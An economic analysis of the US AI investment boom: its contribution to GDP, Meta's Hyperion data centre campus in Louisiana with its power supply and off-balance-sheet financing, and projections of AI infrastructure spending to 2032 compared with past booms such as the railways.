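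Gross domestic income provides another check. It adds up the wages, profits and other incomes that production generates, and in theory it equals GDP. If BEA were missing a growing amount of investment but recording the income from it, domestic income would grow faster than GDP. Real domestic income did grow slightly faster, at a rate of 2.3 per cent against 2.2 per cent for GDP in the second quarter of 2026, and 4.4 per cent against 4.3 per cent in the third. But these 0.1-point gaps are much smaller than the 0.4 points between Goldman Sachs' forecasts. This is weak evidence, because BEA revises both totals and other errors could hide a larger gap, but it is a reason to treat 0.6 points as the top of the range.

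### The level of GDP

These contributions don't show how large the economy would have been without the boom. In Furman's FRB/US simulation, the boom raises GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026 and lowers unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points.

This gain is smaller than the spending itself, which is about 2½ per cent of GDP, for two main reasons. First, Furman counts only the 1.3 per cent of GDP by which spending exceeded its earlier trend. Second, imports supply three quarters of that, or about 1 per cent of GDP, which leaves roughly 0.3 per cent for American builders, suppliers and installers.

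Their wages and profits lead to more spending, which would normally increase the total. But the US economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above target. In the model, the Fed responds by raising interest rates, which reduces house building and other investment that depends on borrowing. This reduction roughly offsets the extra spending.

The boom began in mid-2024, so a 0.3 per cent gain in GDP by the third quarter of 2026 amounts to a little over 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Furman expects above-trend spending to reach 1.6 per cent of GDP by the end of 2026. If it stays there, GDP at the end of 2028 would be about 0.45 per cent higher than without the boom. If it instead rises by another 0.5 per cent of GDP each year, the gain would be about 0.7 per cent.

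The result depends heavily on the import share. If it were 85 per cent instead of 75, the domestic part of the above-trend spending would shrink from about 0.3 to 0.2 per cent of GDP. The result also depends on the model. Furman warns in *What If?*, a web page with the full simulations, that FRB/US tends to show small responses and deals poorly with supply chains and the financial system. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman considers the signs of these "debatable and not large", and Carollo and colleagues find that the effects on productivity across the economy have so far been small. If they grow, they could eventually matter much more than the construction boom.

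### The stock market and consumer spending

Rising share prices have added about as much to GDP as the buildout itself. Including the stock market boom raises Furman's estimate of the gain in GDP to 0.6 per cent, and of the fall in unemployment to 0.3 points. The Fed's main interest rate is about 0.35 points higher than it would have been. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US listed companies since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

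People tend to spend more when their shares rise in value, which economists call the wealth effect. Knightley cites a 2025 Federal Reserve paper that put the average increase in spending for each extra dollar of wealth at 3.5 cents in 1990–2005 and 2.6 cents in the years up to 2020. The average fell because wealth became more concentrated, and the richest fifth of households spend only about 0.8 cents of each extra dollar, compared with 7.5 cents for everyone else.

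Knightley assumes that each extra dollar of wealth adds 1.5 cents to spending today. Household financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT's launch, which at that rate adds about $500 billion of spending. Spread over three and a half years, this comes to $144 billion a year, or 0.44 per cent of GDP. But the calculation attributes the whole increase to AI, including new savings and gains in companies that have little to do with it. Counting only two fifths of the increase, in line with Furman's seven companies, would give less than 0.2 per cent of GDP.

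A Banque de France study by Bigot and Espic (2026) finds a larger effect. Assuming that households spend 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, it attributes about half of the 2 per cent growth in US consumption in 2025 to rising share prices, according to Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). Consumption is around two thirds of GDP, so this is about 0.7 points of GDP growth. But the study covers the whole stock market, whereas Furman's simulation includes only the gains linked to AI and allows interest rates to rise in response. Furman's 0.3 per cent is therefore the better guide to AI's part, though it may be too low because the model tends to show small responses.

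Households' direct spending on AI matters much less. Bank data that Knightley cites suggest that only 2 to 3 per cent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month.

Share gains can also disappear much faster than data centres can. In Furman's model, if both the buildout and the AI share gains reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Chinn considers a fall in share values of about $3 trillion. If consumers spent 2.7 cents less for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by $81 billion a year, or about 0.25 per cent of GDP. Consumption grew by 2.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so this alone would not cause a recession. Lower investment would also reduce imports, which would soften the direct effect on growth. Chinn adds that a disorderly fall in markets would create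 uncertainty that itself depresses spending, an effect FRB/US is badly suited to predicting.

### Whether AI has displaced other investment

According to McKinsey, US data centre investment tripled and total technology investment grew by 50 per cent in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, yet total private productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP. Other investment must therefore have fallen relative to GDP. Knightley found that business investment outside technology fell year on year for six consecutive quarters, from late 2024 to early 2026.

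The finding that total investment was flat is probably out of date, because McKinsey's three-year period ends in late 2025 and hyperscaler capex has since risen by about 80 per cent. Furman reports that business investment is now at its highest share of GDP since 1982. Other investment has continued to fall, but no longer by enough to offset the AI boom. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell by 0.7 points, from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, while spending on AI infrastructure is 1.3 points above its trend.

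The decline has several causes besides AI. Over the past year, factory construction fell by 22 per cent after adjusting for building costs, largely because chip-plant subsidies under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act had run their course. Klein noted in 2025 that warehouse building had surged with online shopping during the pandemic and then returned to normal. The fall in home building also reduces total private investment.

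AI investment can displace other investment by competing for builders, equipment and money. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs' economists found gross margins on data centre construction to be more than twice those on non-technology projects, which gives contractors a strong reason to prefer data centres. Baker cites reports of businesses that could not find construction workers, though the deportation of many workers has contributed to the shortage. Other companies have to pay more for computers. Firms that spend heavily on AI often cut other technology budgets, which changes what they buy but has little effect on total spending.

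The effect on borrowing costs is less certain. Goldman Sachs found that the surge in AI-related debt had raised corporate borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and might have reduced other investment by about $10 billion. Baker reports a common view that AI spending accounts for most of the roughly 1-point rise in the ten-year Treasury yield over the past year, but is unsure, since investors may simply expect higher rates from the Fed. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Goldman Sachs looked at the extra debt that AI companies issue, while Treasury yields also reflect the growth and inflation that investors expect. Furman's estimate that the boom has raised the Fed's main rate by 0.35 points lies between them.

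Goldman Sachs estimates total displacement at about $50 billion, according to *Goldman on the Surge in AI Spending: Bulls and Bears Both Misjudged It* (2026), a report on the same research by the Chinese news service Cailian Press. The 0.7-point fall in other private investment equals about $225 billion a year, so displacement would explain less than a quarter of it. The combined effect of displacement, the wealth effect and the strain on household budgets from higher electricity and other prices is to reduce AI's contribution to growth in 2026 by about 0.1 points.

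This also affects Furman's estimate of the level of GDP. The FRB/US model captures displacement through interest rates but is less able to represent shortages of electricians or memory chips. Goldman Sachs' estimate of displacement is about $40 billion, or roughly 0.1 per cent of GDP, after excluding the $10 billion that works through borrowing costs. If the model misses all of this and most of the lost investment was domestic, the gain from the buildout alone would be closer to 0.2 per cent than 0.3.

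## Meta's Hyperion campus: what it costs, what it consumes and who pays

Meta is building a data centre campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, in rural north-eastern Louisiana. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the total investment at about $30 billion for about 2 GW, excluding computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmark for a complete AI campus, $41 billion per GW, implies more than $80 billion, and computing equipment accounts for most of the difference.

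### What 200 megawatts buys

The benchmark is a 200 MW campus that costs $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh uses a power usage effectiveness (the ratio of the site's total power to the power its computers use) of 1.2, which leaves 167 MW for the computers and 33 MW for cooling, power conversion and lighting. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 GPUs draws about 142 kW, so the site can run about 1,170 racks, or about 1,080 at Epoch AI's ratio of 1.3. Each rack needs liquid cooling because it gives off as much heat as 95 portable heaters in a space the size of a wardrobe.

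Such a site would use as much electricity as 170,000 US households if it ran at full power all year. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about utilisation and overheads, the same racks would use as much as about 115,000 households.

The building costs $11 million per MW and the power supply $2 million. Computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, of which $4.7 billion is for GPU racks at $4 million each and about $0.9 billion is for networks, storage and other equipment. In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh also reached $5.6 billion, assuming that GPU systems take up 70 per cent of the site's 200 MW and cost $40 million per MW. If they instead used all 167 MW available to computers, the whole campus, including the building and power supply, would cost about $9.3 billion.

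### The cost of a gigawatt

Five such campuses add up to 1 GW and $41 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh bases his national total for the years to 2032 on that cost per GW, which is high compared with other estimates. Epoch AI estimates about $30 billion per GW of facility power. The Bank of Italy's estimate of $4.5 million per rack comes to about $26 billion per GW if its racks draw as much power as Van Nieuwerburgh's.

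The per-rack figures help explain the difference. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs about $7 million per rack. The rack itself costs $1 million more than in the Bank of Italy breakdown, and the building and its electrical and cooling systems cost roughly $0.7 million more. Most of the rest is networks, storage and the grid connection.

A reasonable range for a complete campus is therefore $26–41 billion per GW of facility power. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is $49 billion when measured per GW of computing equipment.

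### The campus in Louisiana

Meta has enlarged Hyperion several times. The table combines Meta's October 2025 announcement with two from Louisiana Economic Development, the state's development agency: *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana* and *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. The October 2025 capacity comes from the rating agency S&P.

| | December 2024 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
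|---|---|---|---|
| Announced cost | $10 billion | $27 billion | more than $50 billion |
| Capacity | – | 2.064 GW | 5 GW of computing equipment |
| Floor area | 4 million sq ft | – | nearly 10 million sq ft |
| Construction workers at peak | 5,000 | – | 7,500 |
| Permanent jobs on site | 500 or more | over 500 | about 1,000 |

The original site covers 2,250 acres of former farmland. Meta later bought another 1,400 acres, according to Fortune (2026), bringing the total to about 15 square kilometres. Construction began in December 2024, and Meta's leases on the campus it planned in 2025 start in 2029.

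Meta's accounts allow a rough estimate of the cost to date. In October 2025 Meta moved the campus into a joint venture and kept a 20 per cent stake, which its quarterly report valued at $2.37 billion at the end of March 2026. If both partners have contributed in proportion to their shares, the venture had received about $12 billion in land, buildings and cash by then, out of a planned $27 billion. Some of that may have been unspent cash, and none of it was for servers.

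The construction boom has changed the economy of the parish, which has about 20,000 people. Meta (2026) reports that it has awarded more than $1.6 billion in contracts to Louisiana businesses and will spend over $1 billion on roads, water and other local infrastructure. Sales tax from the construction has paid for teachers' bonuses of up to $50,000. Much of this activity will fade when building ends, because the campus will employ only about 1,000 people, or one for every $50 million of announced investment. Louisiana also offers data centres a sales tax exemption, which limits what the state can collect.

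Less information is available about the campus's water use. Meta plans to return all the water the campus consumes to local watersheds and to pay for wetland restoration, but neither its July announcement nor the state's gives a volume. Replacing water elsewhere in a watershed does not reduce what the campus takes from its own source. Liquid cooling of the chips is a poor guide to water use, because the same coolant can circulate for years. Water use depends more on whether the site gets rid of the heat by evaporating water or with fans and radiators.

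### Power plants and lines

At full size, Hyperion would have 5 GW of computing equipment and a peak draw of about 6 GW, using Van Nieuwerburgh's ratio of 1.2. Under Epoch AI's utilisation assumptions, it would use about 35 TWh a year, four times as much electricity as Seattle.

The local electricity monopoly, Entergy Louisiana, needs approval from the state's Public Service Commission to build power plants and charge customers for them. In August 2025 the commission approved gas-fired plants with 2.25 GW of capacity and at least 1.5 GW of solar power, Broehl (2025) reported in *Louisiana Greenlights Massive Power Projects for Meta Data Center*. The approval also covered a high-voltage line of about 60 miles, according to Mckendry (2026) in *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout*. Entergy started building two of the three gas units in December 2025.

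For the expansion, Entergy has applied to build seven more gas units, four of them near the campus and three in Pointe Coupee Parish, along with three battery installations and more than 250 miles of high-voltage lines. The gas units would have a combined capacity of 5.2 GW, according to E&E News' *Meta plans 7 new gas plants to power massive Louisiana data center*. The commission is due to vote on 16 December 2026, but the decision could be delayed because three groups have asked a court to stop the commission from using a fast-track procedure.

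If the commission agrees, Entergy will have ten gas units for Hyperion, totalling about 7.5 GW. Fortune calculated that this would raise Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30 per cent. So far, Entergy has permission for less than a third of the planned gas capacity.

### Who pays for the electricity

A regulated utility recovers the cost of a power plant, plus a return for its shareholders, through customers' bills over several decades. Entergy's other customers may therefore have to help pay for a plant it builds for Meta, unless Meta's contract covers the whole cost.

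Under a 20-year agreement with Entergy, Meta will pay the full cost of the infrastructure that serves the campus. The two companies expect the agreement to save other customers more than $2 billion over that period, on top of $650 million from the first agreement, because Meta's payments will also cover part of Entergy's existing costs. These estimates depend on Meta staying for the full term.

Other customers could still bear some of the costs of Meta's demand if Entergy buys another gas plant. Entergy wants to pay $1.8 billion for Cottonwood, a 1,263 MW plant in Texas (Walton, 2026, *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant*). Entergy's Louisiana chief executive, Phillip May, denied that any single customer was behind the purchase and pointed to a 2023 plan that forecast a shortage from 2027. R. Lane Sisung, a consultant for the commission's staff, agreed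 that Entergy would eventually need more power but testified that Meta's demand was the main cause of the near-term shortage.

The parties filed a settlement on 4 December (Mckendry, 2026, *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal*). Meta will contribute $238 million to building another Entergy plant, at Westlake, which reduces the amount other customers have to repay. The seller of Cottonwood will cut the sale price by $100 million but recover $93 million of that by charging more for equipment for Meta's second data centre, a cost Meta will pay through its electricity bills.

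For a typical household, the settlement lowers the first-year cost of Cottonwood from $7.27 to $3.60 a month. Sisung expects it to fall to 84 cents once Westlake opens, which Entergy plans for October 2030. Other customers would still pay for part of a plant that Meta's demand brought forward, though they would also use it. Meta's claim that consumers do not pay for its power is therefore too strong. The commission has yet to approve the purchase.

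The larger risk comes after Meta's 20-year agreement ends, because gas plants typically run for 30 years or more. If Meta does not renew and no other large user takes its place, Entergy's remaining customers will have to pay the rest of the plants' cost. IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026), from a think tank critical of fossil fuels, makes this argument and adds that heavy reliance on gas exposes households to swings in its price. However, Louisiana's liquefied natural gas, steel and petrochemical industries also need more power and could absorb some of the surplus.

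One of the plants that Entergy is building for Hyperion has gone over its original budget, according to Hawkins (2026) in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar*. Since October, the state has required data centre companies that want its sales tax exemption to commit in writing to protecting existing customers. But Logan Atkinson Burke, who directs the consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, sees no clear legal way for the state's development agency to enforce those commitments.

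### How Meta financed the campus

Meta started Hyperion on its own and sold most of it in October 2025. It transferred the land and unfinished buildings to a joint venture that is 80 per cent owned by funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private investment firm. According to Meta (2025), the funds paid about $7 billion into the venture, which then paid Meta about $3 billion.

If $7 billion bought 80 per cent, the venture was worth about $8.75 billion after the payment to Meta. The land and buildings Meta contributed were therefore worth about $4.75 billion. Meta took $3 billion of that in cash and kept $1.75 billion as its 20 per cent stake.

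Blue Owl's funds borrowed most of their share. Beignet Investor LLC, a company that exists only for this deal, issued $27.3 billion of bonds to finance the partnership with Meta, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. Beignet is probably the company through which Blue Owl's funds hold their 80 per cent, because Meta described the debt as part of the capital that Blue Owl raised. Van Nieuwerburgh, however, describes Beignet as the joint venture itself. The bonds' buyers included the asset managers PIMCO and BlackRock, which took more than $3 billion, Fortune (2025) reported.

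Van Nieuwerburgh puts the price of Blue Owl's stake at about $2.5 billion, probably because the funds borrowed the other $4.5 billion of their $7 billion payment. Adding $2.5 billion to the debt gives the $30 billion total, of which about 90 per cent is borrowed.

Lenders accepted so much debt because Meta backs it. From 2029, Meta will rent the whole campus under four-year leases that it can renew four times, until the bonds mature in 2049. The initial leases commit it to pay $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. Repaying $27.3 billion in equal instalments over 20 years at the bonds' yield of 6.58 per cent would take about $2.5 billion a year, so rent of $3.1 billion a year would cover the debt and leave something for the owners.

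Four years of rent would not reassure lenders whose loans run for more than 20 years, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta will pay the difference. That amount starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the debt, and falls over time. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

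S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026), which advised on the deal, explains that the rating on such bonds follows the tenant's credit rating when the tenant backs the rent with this kind of guarantee.

Meta also took on some of the construction risk. According to *Study*, an analysis by the investor findvalue23 that draws on S&P's material, Meta has to pay rent from June 2029 even if the buildings are late, though it gets credits that the venture gradually refunds. Meta also covers any costs above 105 per cent of the budget, so on a budget of $27 billion the venture would bear only the first $1.35 billion of any overrun.

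### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

Meta could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Beignet's interest rate is at least one percentage point higher than Meta's would have been, which adds more than $5 billion in interest over the life of the bonds. Meta pays the extra interest through its rent. In return, it keeps the debt off its balance sheet, which protects its credit rating and, in Van Nieuwerburgh's view, helps investors keep valuing it as a software company.

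Under US accounting rules, a company must include a venture like this in its accounts if it controls the activities that matter most to the venture's finances. Meta manages the construction and will manage the property, but it argues that the most important activity is finding new tenants or buyers for the campus, which it does not control. *Hyperion irony* (2026), in the bond-market magazine IFR, reported that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this but listed the question as a critical audit matter, meaning one of the judgements it found hardest. IFR considers Meta's treatment hard to reconcile with how much the bondholders rely on Meta.

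Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee either, because it does not consider a payment probable. S&P also counts the guarantee as zero when it calculates Meta's debt, IFR reported. This can still be consistent with the bonds' high rating, since lenders can value a guarantee highly even if Meta will probably never have to pay. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that Meta will either renew the leases and owe more rent, or leave and might have to pay under the guarantee, and neither obligation is on its balance sheet yet.

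Meta puts its maximum possible loss from the venture at $45.99 billion as of the end of March 2026. That is the sum of the initial rent, the full guarantee, Meta's existing stake and about $3.3 billion it still has to contribute.

### Who loses if Meta leaves early

Meta can leave the campus in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045, and it can give up some buildings and keep others. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, so it appears to apply at each of these dates.

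For example, suppose that Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed value has fallen to $25 billion and Beignet still owes $24 billion. If the campus is worth only $15 billion, Meta pays $10 billion. That payment and a sale at $15 billion would repay the bondholders and leave $1 billion for the owners. If the campus is worth $30 billion, Meta pays nothing, and a sale would leave the owners $6 billion after the debt is repaid.

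Meta thus bears any fall in value below the guaranteed amount. Blue Owl's investors bear most of the loss down to that amount, because they own 80 per cent of the venture and the bondholders have to be paid first. The investors also lose the rent they expected from later leases. Meta shares in these losses through its 20 per cent stake.

The bondholders lose money only if Meta cannot pay or the guarantee's conditions are not met. The worst case for them is a collapse in demand for AI that leaves the campus almost worthless and Meta short of cash. Meta had revenue of $56 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it could probably pay for Hyperion even then. The risk grows as Meta signs more deals like this one.

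In July 2026 Meta made a similar arrangement for a 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock as the 80 per cent partner. The leases again run for four years, and the guarantee starts at about $13 billion, against $12.5 billion of debt (Meta, 2026). The trade publication Capacity reports that borrowing costs for the El Paso bonds were higher, which suggests that investors now want more compensation for this kind of risk.

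### Why $30 billion is not the full cost

The $27 billion budget in Meta's October 2025 announcement covers only the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and connectivity infrastructure on the campus. Meta buys servers and chips separately. In February 2026, for example, it agreed to buy equipment based on AMD chips, with a total capacity of 6 GW, for its data centres. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said only that each GW would cost "double-digit billions" of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026).

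The $27 billion fits the building and power part of Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmark closely, as does the cost of the El Paso campus.

| | Cost | Capacity | Cost per GW | Includes servers and chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, complete campus | $8.2 billion | 0.2 GW | $41 billion | Yes |
| Benchmark, building and power only | $2.6 billion | 0.2 GW | $13 billion | No |
| Hyperion, joint venture's budget | $27 billion | 2.064 GW | $13 billion | No |
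| Hyperion, total in Van Nieuwerburgh | $30 billion | about 2 GW | $15 billion | No |
| El Paso | $14 billion | 1 GW | $14 billion | No |
| Hyperion, July 2026 plan | more than $50 billion | 5 GW | more than $10 billion | Almost certainly not |

The match is not exact, because El Paso's 1 GW and the July plan's 5 GW refer to computing capacity, while the benchmark refers to the whole site's power use. Per GW of computing capacity, the benchmark's building and power cost rises to about $16 billion.

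The $30 billion total probably exceeds the $27 billion budget because of financing costs. Blue Owl's share of the budget is $21.6 billion, but its funds raised almost $30 billion. Rent does not start until 2029, and interest on the bonds until then comes to more than $6 billion, which would explain most of the difference between Blue Owl's share and the amount raised. Entergy pays separately for the power plants and transmission lines upfront, then recovers the cost through its bills.

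With computing equipment included, the 2025 plan costs about $85 billion using Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmark, $62 billion using Epoch AI's and $55 billion using the Bank of Italy's. These totals assume that 2.064 GW is the power use of the whole site. If it is the capacity of the computing equipment alone, the totals are at least a fifth higher.

The July figure of more than $50 billion for 5 GW is best read as a minimum, since the buildings alone would cost about $65 billion at the joint venture's cost per GW. Meta's El Paso announcement similarly described an investment of over $10 billion while putting the cost of buildings and infrastructure at $14 billion. With computing equipment, a 5 GW Hyperion would cost roughly $200–250 billion at today's prices. Meta has not committed to spending that much, and it could fill the buildings gradually or with cheaper chips.

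Hyperion's buildings are also largely missing from the company totals that put US AI spending at 2.5 per cent of GDP. Meta records its 20 per cent stake as an investment in another company, its operating leases do not count as capex, and Blue Owl is not one of the firms in the totals. The Census Bureau's construction statistics should include the buildings as they go up. Spread over about four years, the $27 billion is only about 0.02 per cent of GDP a year, but the omission will grow if more hyperscalers finance campuses this way. The servers will appear in Meta's capex when it buys them.

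## The US plan to 2032 compared with railways, electrification, highways and telecoms

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of the US AI buildout by scaling up the cost of a single campus. In the September 2026 draft, US developers finish 183 GW of data centres by 2032 and another 118 GW after that. The work done from 2025 to 2032 costs about $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63 per cent of GDP a year. That is at least twice AI infrastructure's share of GDP in 2026, and more than railways, highways or telecoms averaged during their booms. The total is an estimate of what many separate companies will build, not an adopted national plan.

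### How the $10.3 trillion adds up

At $41 billion per GW, 183 GW costs $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion of the total covers early work on the 118 GW that opens after 2032 and cost increases of about 4 per cent a year. The 4 per cent assumption comes from Xu, in *The Biggest Investment Wave in History*, a Chinese news report on a podcast interview with Van Nieuwerburgh. If developers finish the same amount of capacity each year, these increases raise the cost of the 183 GW to about $8.6 trillion. That leaves about $1.7 trillion for the later projects, roughly a quarter of their full cost.

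The March 2026 draft used simpler arithmetic. Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied 200 GW by the same cost per GW to get $8.2 trillion, then divided that by eight years of GDP, assuming 5 per cent annual growth in current prices, to get 2.8 per cent. The calculation left out rising costs and any project that opens after 2032. The 200 GW was also for the seven years from 2026 to 2032, and using seven years of GDP would have raised the share to 3.1 per cent.

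| | March 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity finished by 2032 | 200 GW | 183 GW | 188 GW |
| Investment, 2025–2032 | $8.2 trillion | $10.3 trillion | nearly $9 trillion |
| Average share of GDP | 2.8% | 3.63% | 3.2% |

The October figures come from *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (Greenstein, 2026). If costs rise by 4 per cent a year, 188 GW built at an even pace would cost about $8.9 trillion, so the October figures probably leave out the work on later projects.

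The assumed rate of economic growth matters much less. The September share implies that GDP in current prices grows by about 4 per cent a year. Growth of 5 per cent would lower the share to about 3.5 per cent, Xu reports, and even real growth of 4 per cent a year would lower it only to about 3 per cent. The cost per GW matters more, since using Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion instead of $41 billion would lower the share from 3.63 per cent to about 2.7 per cent.

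### How much of the pipeline developers will build

The March draft costed all of the 200 GW that developers had announced or planned. The newer version uses what Greenstein calls a "realized-capacity scenario", based on a consulting firm's data on thousands of planned and actual projects. This scenario assumes that developers eventually build 301 GW, the sum of the 183 GW and the 118 GW. Large users have asked US grid operators to connect more than three times as much, over 1,000 GW, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip and data centre industries. SemiAnalysis considers the vast majority of these requests highly speculative, and notes that the total has roughly doubled since December 2025.

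About a third of US data centre projects have historically been abandoned, according to *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025). If the same share of the March draft's 200 GW is abandoned, the remaining 133 GW would cost $5.5 trillion, or 1.9 per cent of GDP.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It forecasts that customers will use only 25 per cent of the power planned for sites above 100 MW, partly because half of the sites that are built will fall short of their planned capacity. That rate cannot apply to the March draft's list, because a quarter of 200 GW would cost only $2 trillion over eight years, and the five largest spenders alone will have spent $1.2 trillion worldwide in 2025 and 2026. The rate would fit a longer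 and more speculative list of projects.

The scenario needs an average of 23 GW a year. The data firm IIR Energy expects about 37 GW to open in 2027, but developers had not begun clearing land for 20 GW of that by early August, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026). The median project takes about 18 months after land clearing begins, so another firm, SynMax, expects completions in the low 20s of GW. That is about the average the scenario needs, but developers would have to keep up that pace until 2032 and make up for any shortfall in 2025 and 2026. Utilities' ability to supply the power is a separate constraint.

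### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The forecasts for the next two years are lower than Van Nieuwerburgh's average, and they measure different things.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 1.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | AI investment in the US |
| Apollo (Slok) | – | 3.1% | about 3% | Hyperscalers' capex |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2.4% | 3.4% | – | All capex of five US firms, worldwide |

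The highest figure, from Wachter and Wachter, is the least certain. None of the five companies has published guidance for 2027, so they estimate each one's capex from contracts, lease commitments and revenue targets. They base Amazon's $285 billion partly on computing capacity it has promised to OpenAI and Anthropic. Their estimates total $1,090 billion. The share for 2027 is more likely to be about 3.2 per cent, because GDP has grown faster than they assumed.

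Much of the gap between this forecast and Goldman Sachs' comes from the difference between worldwide capex and US investment. If 70 per cent of the $1,090 billion is spent in the US, subtracting the firms' 2022 spending as ordinary investment leaves about $650 billion, or 1.9 per cent of GDP. The other companies in Goldman Sachs' count would need to add about $185 billion to reach 2.5 per cent. This is plausible, since Wachter and Wachter expect a handful of firms outside the big five to spend about $95 billion this year.

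Brandsaas and colleagues combine abandonment rates with construction times and still get a wide range of possible outcomes for 2027, from $360 billion to $930 billion, or roughly 1.1 to 2.8 per cent of GDP. Goldman Sachs thinks analysts' forecasts of the companies' 2027 capex are probably too low. Its leading indicators, such as chip-making equipment imports in Taiwan and South Korea and the price of renting GPUs, are near the top of their range since 2022.

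None of these forecasts easily adds up to $10.3 trillion. If Goldman Sachs is right up to 2028, and spending in 2025 was $434 billion (the corrected worldwide total for the five companies), the US would have spent about $2.8 trillion by the end of 2028. Reaching Van Nieuwerburgh's September total would then require another $7.5 trillion over the next four years, or almost 5 per cent of GDP a year. The smaller October total would require about 4 per cent. If spending stayed at 2.8 per cent of GDP from 2028, the eight-year total would be about $7.1 trillion, an average of 2.5 per cent of GDP.

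Greenstein thinks companies could plausibly build half of the October scenario, which would average 1.6 per cent of GDP. Combined with Goldman Sachs' forecasts, that would mean spending falls to about 1.1 per cent of GDP in 2029–2032, well below today's level. Greenstein's main point is that a scenario shows what follows from certain assumptions, while a forecast has to allow for prices, bottlenecks and politics. News reports have blurred this distinction. For example, EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) calls the $10.3 trillion the paper's "central case". An average of about 2.5 per cent is a better guide than 3.63, as long as the boom does not end before 2032.

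### A 2024 forecast that proved too low

Some forecasts of AI spending have been too high, while others that looked extravagant were too low. In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected in *Situational Awareness*, his essay series on the pace of AI progress, that worldwide AI investment would reach about $500 billion in 2026, more than $1 trillion a year by 2027, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

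Goldman Sachs' estimate for 2026 is $1 trillion, twice Aschenbrenner's figure. His $2 trillion for 2028 is also plausible, because Goldman Sachs expects AI investment of 1.4 per cent of world GDP that year, or about $1.7 trillion. His $8 trillion for 2030 looks far too high. Investment would have to quadruple in the two years after 2028, while in a separate Goldman Sachs model, based on analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales, it rises from $765 billion in 2026 to only $1.6 trillion a year, apparently by 2031.

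By contrast, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz's forecast was too low. He assumed that OpenAI would account for 30 per cent of the market and projected $983 billion of AI infrastructure spending in 2030, a level the world passed in 2026.

### How AI ranks among earlier booms

Van Nieuwerburgh has also revised the figures for earlier booms. The table shows both the averages from the March draft and those that Xu reports from the autumn interview. The peak-year figures are from Tunguz, except the housing figure, which is from Slok.

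| | Average, March draft | Average, autumn | Peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals | – | 0.66% | – |
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.2% (1870–1890) | 6.0% (1870) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | 0.5% | – |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 1.1% | 2.0% (1964) |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.1% | 1.2% (2000) |
| Housing | – | – | 6.6% (2005) |
| AI (projected) | 2.8% (2025–2032) | 3.63% (2025–2032) | at least 2.8% (Goldman Sachs, 2028) |

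AI ranks first by average share of GDP, but railways had a far higher peak than any AI forecast for 2027 or 2028. A Columbia Business School article mixes the two measures when it says AI's 2.8 per cent average is larger than the railway boom "at its peak". AI's average exceeds the railways' 26-year average of 2.4 per cent, not their peak.

Adding up the yearly shares gives a third ranking. Eight years of AI spending at 3.63 per cent come to 29 per cent of one year's GDP. The railways' total was higher, at about 46 per cent on the autumn figures and 62 per cent on the March ones, because that boom lasted much longer. AI would therefore have the highest average yearly share of these booms but not the largest total. The best comparison would be with the railways' busiest eight years, which probably averaged well above 2.4 per cent.

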